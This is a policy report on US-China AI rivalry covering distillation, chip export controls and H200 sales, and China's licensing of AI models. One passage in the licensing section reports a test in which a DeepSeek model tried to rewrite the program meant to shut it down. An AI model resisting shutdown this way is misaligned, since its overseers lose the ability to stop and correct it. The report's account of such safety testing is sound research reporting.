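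On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models since 2024. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said that the companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had bought subscriptions to the models in bulk and taken "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

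The US government had been acting against distillation since the spring. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique. Companies do often use it to make small versions of their own large models, but the American complaint is about taking a competitor's outputs without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the practice as one of several ways around China's shortage of compute.

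Some analysts give more credit to efficiency. The chip analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese attention mechanisms were about ten times simpler to compute. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, said that Chinese models handled around 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost.

More efficient attention lowers the cost of training and running a model, while distillation can teach a model to solve harder problems. Neither does both by itself, so a lab short of chips would want to use them together. The test results do not distinguish between the two either. We would expect weak scores on private tests from a model that had copied answers, but also from one whose developer had tuned it too closely to public tests.

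Moonshot's results suggest that Chinese labs can now improve their models a good deal through their own training. The reinforcement learning that raised Kimi's hacking score relies on practice tasks rather than answers to imitate. Moonshot could still have used American models to write or grade the tasks.

### What a follower does when the leader stops

The effect of American restraint depends partly on how much Chinese labs rely on American models. Suppose American companies stop improving their models while the best Chinese developer is 7 points behind and gaining 14 points a year. The developer can still copy the existing American models, so it catches up in six months. After that, it has no stronger model to learn from.

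| Share of Chinese progress that needs a stronger American model | Chinese position a year after the American stop |
|---|---|
| None | 7 points ahead |
| Half | 3.5 points ahead |
| All | Level |

Even a follower that depends entirely on copying the leader's models will reach the level at which the leader stops. If the leader stops alone at a dangerous level, the follower will get there only about six months later. Restricting access to the leader's models earlier would do more to slow such a follower, because it needs to query the models to copy them, but would do little to slow a developer with its own methods.

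Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch's index has been American, and the newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". This pattern could arise because Chinese labs depend on American ones, or because the two groups are improving independently at the same speed, one of them with fewer chips. American progress has not paused in that time, so nobody has seen what Chinese labs would do without a leader. The middle row seems the most likely, since these labs develop their own methods but also save effort by seeing what has worked elsewhere.

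Chinese CFC makers had no such dependence, since they used an old, well-known process and could have kept expanding whatever DuPont did. Chinese AI labs would probably slow down somewhat if American ones did, which makes American restraint less futile than a CFC cut without China would have been. Successful action against distillation could weaken this effect over time by pushing Chinese labs to rely on their own methods, much as chip controls pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei.

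Negotiators would have much less time with AI, however. China joined the ozone treaty almost four years after governments agreed on it, and the other members had time to wait. With a lag of four to ten months, a Chinese developer could exceed an American limit long before negotiations of that length had finished.

The lag also affects which limits each side would prefer. A ceiling at the current American level would let Chinese labs catch up before it restricted them. A freeze on all new training would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have more reason to refuse it or ask for something in return.

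## American chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

Chinese AI developers can raise money at home, but they cannot buy enough good chips. Access to American chips is therefore the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for limits on AI, though it has never done so. Since 2022 it has closed the chip trade, opened it and partly closed it again for other reasons, and China's response gives some idea of how much it would value such an offer. When the United States let Nvidia sell the fairly powerful H200 chip in 2026, Chinese companies wanted it, but their government kept most of the chips out.

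### From a ban to a taxed sale

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies could use to build frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. Officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse them.

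Nvidia responded with chips that just complied with the rules, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used to train V3. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to talks over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

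Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and its American competitor AMD a similar chip, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that put this into effect in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

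The rule limits how powerful the chips can be by requiring a score below 21,000. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained banned.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's H200 chips, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that only chips exported from the United States qualified for the easier review. Nvidia therefore had to import them, pay a 25 percent tariff, have an independent laboratory test them, and then export them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collected the money as an import tariff.

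The seller also had to show that American customers had enough supply and that there were checks on who would use the chips, including remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers.

| Date | What Washington did | What it asked for in return |
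|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most powerful AI chips | Nothing |
| October 2023 | Banned the H800 | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales | Nothing |
| July–August 2025 | Reopened H20 sales | Rare-earth magnets; 15% of revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales case by case | 25% payment; supply, testing and customer checks |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Nothing |

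None of these steps came with a condition on AI safety. A Chinese company could buy H200s without testing its models for dangerous abilities or accepting any limit on what it released. The two governments also kept AI safety and chip controls separate in their talks. AI safety was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but the US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip controls (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

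### China's import checks

Beijing had been discouraging purchases of American chips since the H20. Within weeks of the reopening in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. The H200 was a much better chip, but it got a similar reception. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that on the day the January rule came out, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

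Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reports of the limit per buyer range from 75,000 to 100,000 chips. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his estimate also covered Hong Kong.

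The United States may have caused some of the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But buyers also needed Beijing's approval. In August Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing decided each case separately and required companies to keep most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy outside the mainland. In mid-September Chinese customs was still blocking chips that Washington had licensed.

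By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives both figures and attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology.

These reports seem to conflict with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. Part of the explanation is that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, although it is a separate customs territory. The United States therefore counts a chip stored there as having reached China, but mainland customs does not. The Hong Kong figure is still hard to reconcile with the sales, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000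 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

Beijing seems to have rationed American chips rather than boycotted them. It let the largest companies have some, while leaving enough unmet demand to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. This left Chinese AI developers short of chips, because Huawei could not make nearly enough to replace the ones in Hong Kong. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips than the H200, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. Both motives would have led to much the same behaviour at the border, so we cannot tell from the import figures which mattered more.

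### Smuggled and rented chips

Some Chinese companies got American chips without a licence from either government. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips, three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

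The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether it was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Singapore has also looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes these investigations. Neither government has said how many chips reached China.

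In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the lax enforcement was in effect a concession to China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned that month after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

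Renting chips was a larger gap in the rules than smuggling them, at least on paper, because the controls applied to shipping chips but generally not to using them remotely. A Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not have imported. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

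Smuggling and renting chips both reduce what a legal supply is worth to China. If a company can already get what it needs in these ways, a licence only lowers its prices and risk. Moonshot might still have saved a lot with a legal supply, if the documents showing it paying 4.5 times the American rate for Nvidia servers are genuine.

### The November tightening

Three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Washington moved to close the rental gap in its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. That fits reports of a quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick.

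Suppliers of advanced American chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million on the scale that rates an H200 at about 15,800, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting work between sites. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster with nearly three times the threshold's computing power, using chips that calculate about as fast as an H200.

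Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion there higher than normal, but it makes an exception for American companies. It formally cancels most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

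The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly hour of talks amid friction over chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), the leaders made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. If Washington had wanted to use chips as an inducement, it could have kept the rule in draft and offered to soften it in return for a concession.

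Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's absence, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped selling the H200 to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing its market. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had lobbied for the H200 sales for months, so shipments may resume now that he is back.

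In early December 2026, Chinese companies could not legally import Nvidia's best chips or rent large numbers of them abroad without an American licence. The November rule does not appear to have ended case-by-case review of the H200, but Nvidia was not shipping any to China.

### The case for selling

The best argument for selling chips to China is that Huawei would otherwise take the market. Every H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that a Chinese chipmaker does not get, and developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Kessler made the same point in a January 2026 press release, which said that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

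Beijing seems to agree with this analysis, which is good evidence for it. It would have had little reason to turn away chips its companies badly needed unless buying them threatened China's own industry. But the refusal also makes the policy hard to carry out, since Washington cannot keep China dependent on chips that Chinese customs will not admit. The effort to replace them was also well under way by 2026, with DeepSeek serving customers on Huawei chips and Alibaba renting out its own.

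Trump defended the sales by saying they would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Licensed sales to China have been modest so far, at $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the same quarter. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million. Sales could grow much larger if Beijing relaxed its checks.

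### The case against selling

Opponents mainly worry that the sales will strengthen China's AI developers, and they have a good case. An H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 that Epoch AI uses as its unit, so the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would have more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre and about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. That many chips would end much of the shortage that DeepSeek's founder complains about.

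The other objection is that the Chinese military could use the chips. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. She accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and the administration of letting him. Licence conditions offer limited protection, because American officials cannot easily check how a chip is used once it is in a Chinese data centre.

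A ban may not stop military use either. An army could probably run a model for planning or analysing images on a few thousand chips, and smugglers have moved that many. Training a frontier model and serving it to millions of people takes far more chips, and that many are harder to hide. Export controls are therefore better suited to slowing China's AI companies than to keeping American chips from its armed forces.

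Neither side of the debate in Washington over chip sales to China has paid much attention to limits on AI. Supporters want China to keep buying American chips, while opponents want to deny Chinese labs compute so that China falls behind. A deal that traded chips for safety rules would disappoint both, because it would give the labs that compute and put sales at risk over something unrelated to trade.

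### Chips as a side payment

The H200 episode is an imperfect test of chips as a side payment. Washington asked for more than the normal price, so the chips were not really a gift, and it did not ask for any limits on AI. China's response can therefore show how much it values American chips, but not whether it would accept limits to get them.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was much less keen and could block them at the border. The ozone negotiators faced a milder version of this problem in the late 1980s, when China's Ministry of Chemical Industry feared depending on imported substitutes for CFCs. The State Planning Commission's main objection then was the cost of giving up CFCs, which money could cover. In 2026 the main objection seems to be dependence, which more American chips would increase. A promise of chips might therefore appeal to Alibaba or DeepSeek without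 persuading the officials who would have to sign an agreement.

American policy reversals gave those officials another reason for caution. Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months in 2025. H200 exports became possible in January 2026, were still minimal in July, and ended by November. To illustrate how much such reversals can matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that American chips are worth 10 a year to China for five years, and that relying on them sets back its own chip industry, a loss of 25.

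| | Reliable supply | 30% chance each year of a permanent cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the chips | 50 | 27.7 |
| Cost to China's chip industry | 25 | 25 |
| Net gain | 25 | 2.7 |

In the second column, the first year's supply is certain. The value falls to 7 in the second year, 4.9 in the third, and so on. China would gain from a deal with a reliable supply as long as it lost less than 25 from the limits on AI, but if the supply were unreliable, even a loss of 3 would be too much.

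A president could not easily make the supply reliable. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips. Either measure, or a later administration, could undo any promise Trump made to Xi. A company can also withdraw on its own, as Nvidia did in November while it still had permission to sell.

A side payment also has to be easy to stop if the recipient breaks the agreement. The Multilateral Fund could stop because it paid China in yearly instalments, after auditors had checked the country's CFC output. Washington could likewise withhold the next shipment of chips, but those already in China would keep working for years. The threat to withhold shipments would be strongest while Chinese companies still wanted newer American chips, and it would weaken as Huawei's chips improved.

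Rented compute is easier to withdraw, because the chips stay abroad and the operator can end a customer's access. Washington is now using the November rule to restrict such access, but it could also grant licences under it, renew them every year and make them depend on how the customer behaves. Chinese companies would probably accept that arrangement, since they have rented chips abroad for years. Beijing has at least tolerated something close to it, since its import policy told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. But it could object that its AI developers would be relying on computers that Washington could switch off.

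## Chinese state licensing of AI models

If China accepted limits on AI, its government would have to enforce them on Chinese developers, and it could adapt a procedure it already has. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public has had to assess the service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials designed this system mainly to control the AI output that Chinese users see, so it doesn't cover most of what common limits would restrict. Export rules that China announced in October 2026 cover a small part of the rest.

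### What a company must do before launch

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued together. China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains, so companies also have to follow older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Registration is compulsory for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which presumably includes any general-purpose chatbot. To launch one, a company has to take these steps:

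1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers. At least 90 percent must be acceptable.
3. It files its algorithm with the CAC's central office and the service itself with the CAC's provincial office, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
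4. It labels the images and videos that the service generates. If the service can make synthetic media, it also has to verify users' identities, for example by phone number.

The two percentages come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Legally, the company files documents rather than applying for a permit, but it cannot launch the service until the filing is complete, so registration works much like a licence.

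After launch, the company must remove illegal content, retrain the model to stop producing it, and report it to the authorities. It must also reassess the model after important updates. CAC inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

Penalties come partly from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which China revised in late 2025 to add a clause on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *China TMT* that AI enforcement intensified in late 2025, but one of its examples, the registration of 73 more services, is not a penalty.

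The number of registered services has grown quickly. The first three figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the fourth comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last figure adds the 48 new services listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

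| Date | Registered services |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |

By February 2026, another 481 applications had gone through a simpler local procedure for products that run on a model somebody else has already registered. These totals count only successful registrations, so they don't show how often the CAC turns a company away.

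### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 types of risk and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Types of risk | Questions per type | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist values | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | By sex, age or region |
| Business violations | 5 | 20 | Copying, leaking trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Privacy, reputation, health |
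| Sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Wrong or useless medical answers |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

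If the 90 percent pass mark applies to the whole sample, as the standard's definition suggests, a model could fail every question about one type of risk and still pass. A model tested on 2,000 questions can give 200 bad answers. If 50 of the questions were about the same risk, failing all of them would lower its score by only 2.5 percentage points. This is a reasonable way to judge a chatbot that occasionally says something offensive, because the company can correct it later, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

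None of the 31 types specifically covers hacking, weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. Officials could probably stretch "endangering national security" to cover some of this, but they would still be judging a model's answers, whereas the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 attempted tested what a model could do on its own. The standard's closest requirement is to check models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

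DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft the standard. Such involvement is normal for technical standards and probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave the companies a say in how strict the tests would be. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

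### What companies can do without registering

The Interim Measures exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size without registering it, and can use it internally to write code or design its next model. A service offered only outside mainland China is also exempt.

A company could finish training a model in January, use it internally until June, sell it abroad from July and launch it in China in September. It would not have to register the model until September, eight months after training ended. Chinese models trail American ones by about four to eight months, so a model that matched the frontier in January could be out of date before the CAC assessed it.

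China's ethics rules may cover some of this earlier work. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, a law firm's guide, lists the kinds of development that appear to need an ethics review, including models that can mobilise the public and highly autonomous systems for use where safety or health is at risk. A review could in principle stop a project before launch. But the list classifies systems by purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose model could say it had no dangerous purpose in mind.

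The Measures do not mention published weights. A company that puts weights online is not obviously providing a service, although it would need to register a chatbot that ran on the same model. Most large developers do both, so the CAC usually assesses some version of their models. It does not assess the altered copies that people make from the published weights.

The government's own use of AI is a larger exemption. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that officials value open weights partly because government departments, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline on classified data. These uses are exempt because they are not public services. Common limits would have to bind the state as well as companies, so China would need more than a system for licensing companies.

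### Moves to cover extreme risks

Chinese officials and their advisers have written much more about extreme risks since 2025. The committee behind the test standard also publishes a general guide, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the framework's second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, that one aim was to protect the long-term survival of humanity.

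A third version followed in September 2026. That month, *AI Safety in China*, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, also reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks from AI. Xi Jinping had spoken publicly of "loss of control" in July. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion, thinks this was the first time Xi had mentioned that risk specifically in AI, but is not sure that China's leaders are worried about the same thing as foreign safety researchers.

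The framework is guidance and does not add to what a company must prove before launch. The binding rules of 2026 deal with narrower problems. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on AI companions that requires parental consent for children under 14. According to the University of Cologne's account of what appears to be the same regulation, providers need a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Chinese regulators are therefore used to thresholds that trigger an assessment, though these depend on how many users a service has rather than on its abilities.

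The committee that writes the guide also writes the tests, so it could turn some of the guide's warnings into test questions without creating a new institution. Chinese researchers already have some of the testing methods. In November 2026 Concordia AI found that, in 40 percent of tests without DeepSeek's online safeguards, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the program that would shut it down. With the safeguards, it did so in 12 percent. A model that behaved like this could still pass the CAC's tests, because they do not cover such behaviour.

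### Export rules and open weights

Beijing began to consider limits on China's most advanced models in the summer of 2026. Cheung and Wang report that the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss the limits. In May, at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court, the law professor Chen Bing had proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to file ordinary open models, would need a security assessment for frontier ones, and generally could not publish models that affect national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software.

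The government chose a milder version in October. In the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. The ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would treat a model on the restricted list:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or paid connection | No licence needed |
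| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| By installing it on their own servers under a private deal | Ordinary licence |

The rules would not apply to technology that is already public. They would ban some exports, including AI technology for generating malware and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. The spokesperson said that controls on dangerous technology would help keep AI under human control. But an export ban would not stop a Chinese company from developing malware-generating AI or using it inside China.

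While the list is still a draft, companies have to register these exports in advance. On the form, they mainly have to state who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what price. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials are unlikely to have tested the models for dangerous abilities in that time.

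The registration still matters because it gives Chinese officials a chance to stop a model before its developer publishes it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, but is not doing so. Officials could easily make an automatic licence conditional. Before the new rules, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government could already stop open-model releases "through legal or other means". He concluded that officials had not found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

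Webster thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. That seems right, and it fits the October draft, which is strictest about malware. He does not expect fear of dissidents to have the same effect. China already checks the identity of people who go online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Some developers have started to hold back weights on their own initiative. In September Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed it was the first Chinese lab to do so publicly. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for a model's online service and its open release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)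 reports that the company will compare each new model with the best open model and the leading closed ones. If that comparison decides whether a model is released openly, the threshold will rise whenever competitors improve. Moonshot's promise on hacking has the same weakness. But the state could adopt DeepSeek's separate approval for weights.

### The state's other levers

Beijing can influence AI companies without a licensing rule. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, which gives officials a channel into private companies, although outsiders can rarely tell how much it affects decisions. Regulators can also hold up a share sale, as they did with Moonshot, and companies must now register with the Ministry of Commerce before a foreigner takes control of listed AI technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in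 early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to travel to the United States.

These levers work well for sending a company a general message but are less suitable for enforcing a precise limit. For example, a founder who cannot travel may still not know how capable a model is allowed to be. Their use also depends on what leaders want at the time, and another government could not easily tell whether Beijing was using them.

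Controlling chips would be more useful for limiting training, because it applies before a model exists. Beijing already decides case by case which companies can import Nvidia's H200, and Reuters reported in late 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. It could require companies to report their largest training runs as a condition of getting an import licence or buying chips from Huawei. This system would not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but since November the United States has required licences for large amounts of rented compute. Together, the two governments could in principle track most of the chips that a Chinese developer would need for a frontier model, except smuggled ones.

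### How an international limit would reach a developer

An international limit would have to pass through six steps before it changed what a Chinese developer did.

| Step | What exists | What China would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | No treaty limits on AI models | A limit that both sides can measure |
| Domestic rule | Rules for public services; draft export list | Rules for training, internal use and state bodies |
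| Licence condition | Registration before public launch; export registration | A ceiling on dangerous abilities or compute |
| Test | Questions about 31 content risks | Tests of hacking, weapons and loss of control |
| Inspection | Power to demand explanations and data from providers | Checks on data centres; access for foreign inspectors |
| Penalty | Suspension of a public service; penalties in other laws | Penalties for illegal training or publication |

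Suppose a hypothetical agreement forbade anyone to publish the weights of a model that completes more than half the steps in the network attack that K3 attempted. Moonshot could not have published K3, which averaged 17 of 32 steps (53 percent), but Z.ai could still have published GLM-5.2, which completed 11 (34 percent).

China could enforce this limit mostly by changing existing rules. The Ministry of Commerce would stop licensing open releases automatically and ask for a test result first. A state laboratory would run the test, and inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of the model's file so that the company could not later publish a different file.

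Enforcing a cap on the compute used to train a model would take much more than the current licensing system. The CAC usually learns about a model shortly before launch, and its tests examine the model's answers, so a developer could break the cap and still register the model. China would have to list its large computing clusters, make their operators report long training runs and send inspectors to check. Officials could use sales and import records to locate many of the chips, but they would still have to distinguish training from serving customers.

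### Whether Beijing would enforce a limit

The best argument for relying on the Chinese state is its speed. The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023 and put them into force five weeks later. Export registration began on the day the ministries announced it. There are also perhaps only a few dozen frontier developers, far fewer than the registered services, and officials know who most of them are.

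Writing good tests takes longer. China had a draft of the current standard in May 2024, and the final version took effect 18 months later. A test of hacking or biological knowledge would probably be harder to write than a list of forbidden subjects, and would go out of date as models improved. China could save time by adopting tests that American and British institutes already use, if it trusted them.

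Acting quickly would not help if Beijing didn't want to enforce the limit. Cheung and Wang argue that the state and the labs want many of the same things from open models. Foreign developers improve the models for free, which partly makes up for China's shortage of compute. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models, and countries that use the models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. A limit on open weights would therefore hurt the state as well as the companies. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough compute to threaten China with the models and the United States has better ones. But Zhipu benefits from that view, and criminals who lack compute can rent it.

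Given these shared aims, Beijing would be more likely to enforce some limits than others. It has its own reasons to stop people from using Chinese models to attack Chinese networks, but much less reason to hold back a model that helps China catch up with the United States, unless American companies visibly hold back too.

Local governments may also hinder enforcement. Companies register their services through the CAC's provincial offices, and a province that wants AI jobs and tax revenue has little interest in delaying its best-known developer. Unlike China's early CFC programme, the AI licensing system has involved local offices from the start, but local officials do not always help with enforcement, as the reported warnings to CFC-11 factories suggest. An office in Hangzhou could hardly hide a new DeepSeek model from Beijing, but a lesser-known company quietly building a large cluster of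 chips would be easier to overlook.

### What outsiders could check

Foreign governments would have trouble verifying any of this. The Interim Measures require inspectors to keep state and commercial secrets, so an official who shared details of a company's model with a foreign inspector could be breaking Chinese law. An agreement would need an exception to this rule, and Beijing might resist one for models that its armed forces also use.

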